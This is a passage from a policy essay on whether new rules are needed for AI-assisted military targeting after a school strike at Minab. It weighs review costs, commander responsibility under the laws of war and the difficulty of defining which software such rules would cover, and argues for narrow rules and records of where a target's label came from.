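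Giving each of 1,000 targets a ten-minute review at four stages before a strike would take more than 80 people a full eight-hour shift. If the reviewers at all four stages read the same record, requiring one check against a separate source instead would take less time and probably catch more errors.

Records of reasoning also have limits. A language model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and a vision model that labels a truck produces no written reasoning. For a target like the school, a record of where the label came from would be more useful.

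### The argument that existing law is enough

A defender of the current rules can point to Minab. The laws of war already required verification, and US doctrine already required current data. If people broke those rules, adding another would not have saved the school, and a headquarters that skips one required check under pressure may well skip another.

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use, according to a provision quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. They are also responsible for obeying the laws of war. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions."

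New rules could also delay tools that prevent mistakes. Several targeting experts hope that more AI will help, for example through automatic checks against public maps. A long approval process could leave staff without such a check for a year. Defence Secretary Hegseth argued more broadly against delay in a January 2026 memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

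It is also hard to define which programs a rule should cover. Maven handles fuel, personnel and weather data as well as targets, and almost any program in a headquarters supports some decision. A rule that covered them all could require legal review of a spreadsheet. Detailed rules may also go out of date before Congress can change them. Basumallik and colleagues would limit that risk by having the rules expire after one or two years.

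The point about definition is a good reason for narrow rules, but not for having none. A requirement could apply only to software that nominates targets or recommends lethal force, the same limit Rosen and Anderson-Samways put on their proposal for a named accountable person. It could also exempt urgent fixes, so that a new check against public maps wouldn't have to wait.

The commander's responsibility is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and Just Security considers commanders unlikely to be prosecuted if nobody had warned them that a record was wrong. A commander who believed in good faith a display that showed no sign of a problem might therefore face no criminal penalty, and the threat of one can't help a commander notice a date that isn't on the screen. The doctrine holds the commander responsible for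 the strike, but the people who choose what the display shows decide how much of the evidence the commander can check.
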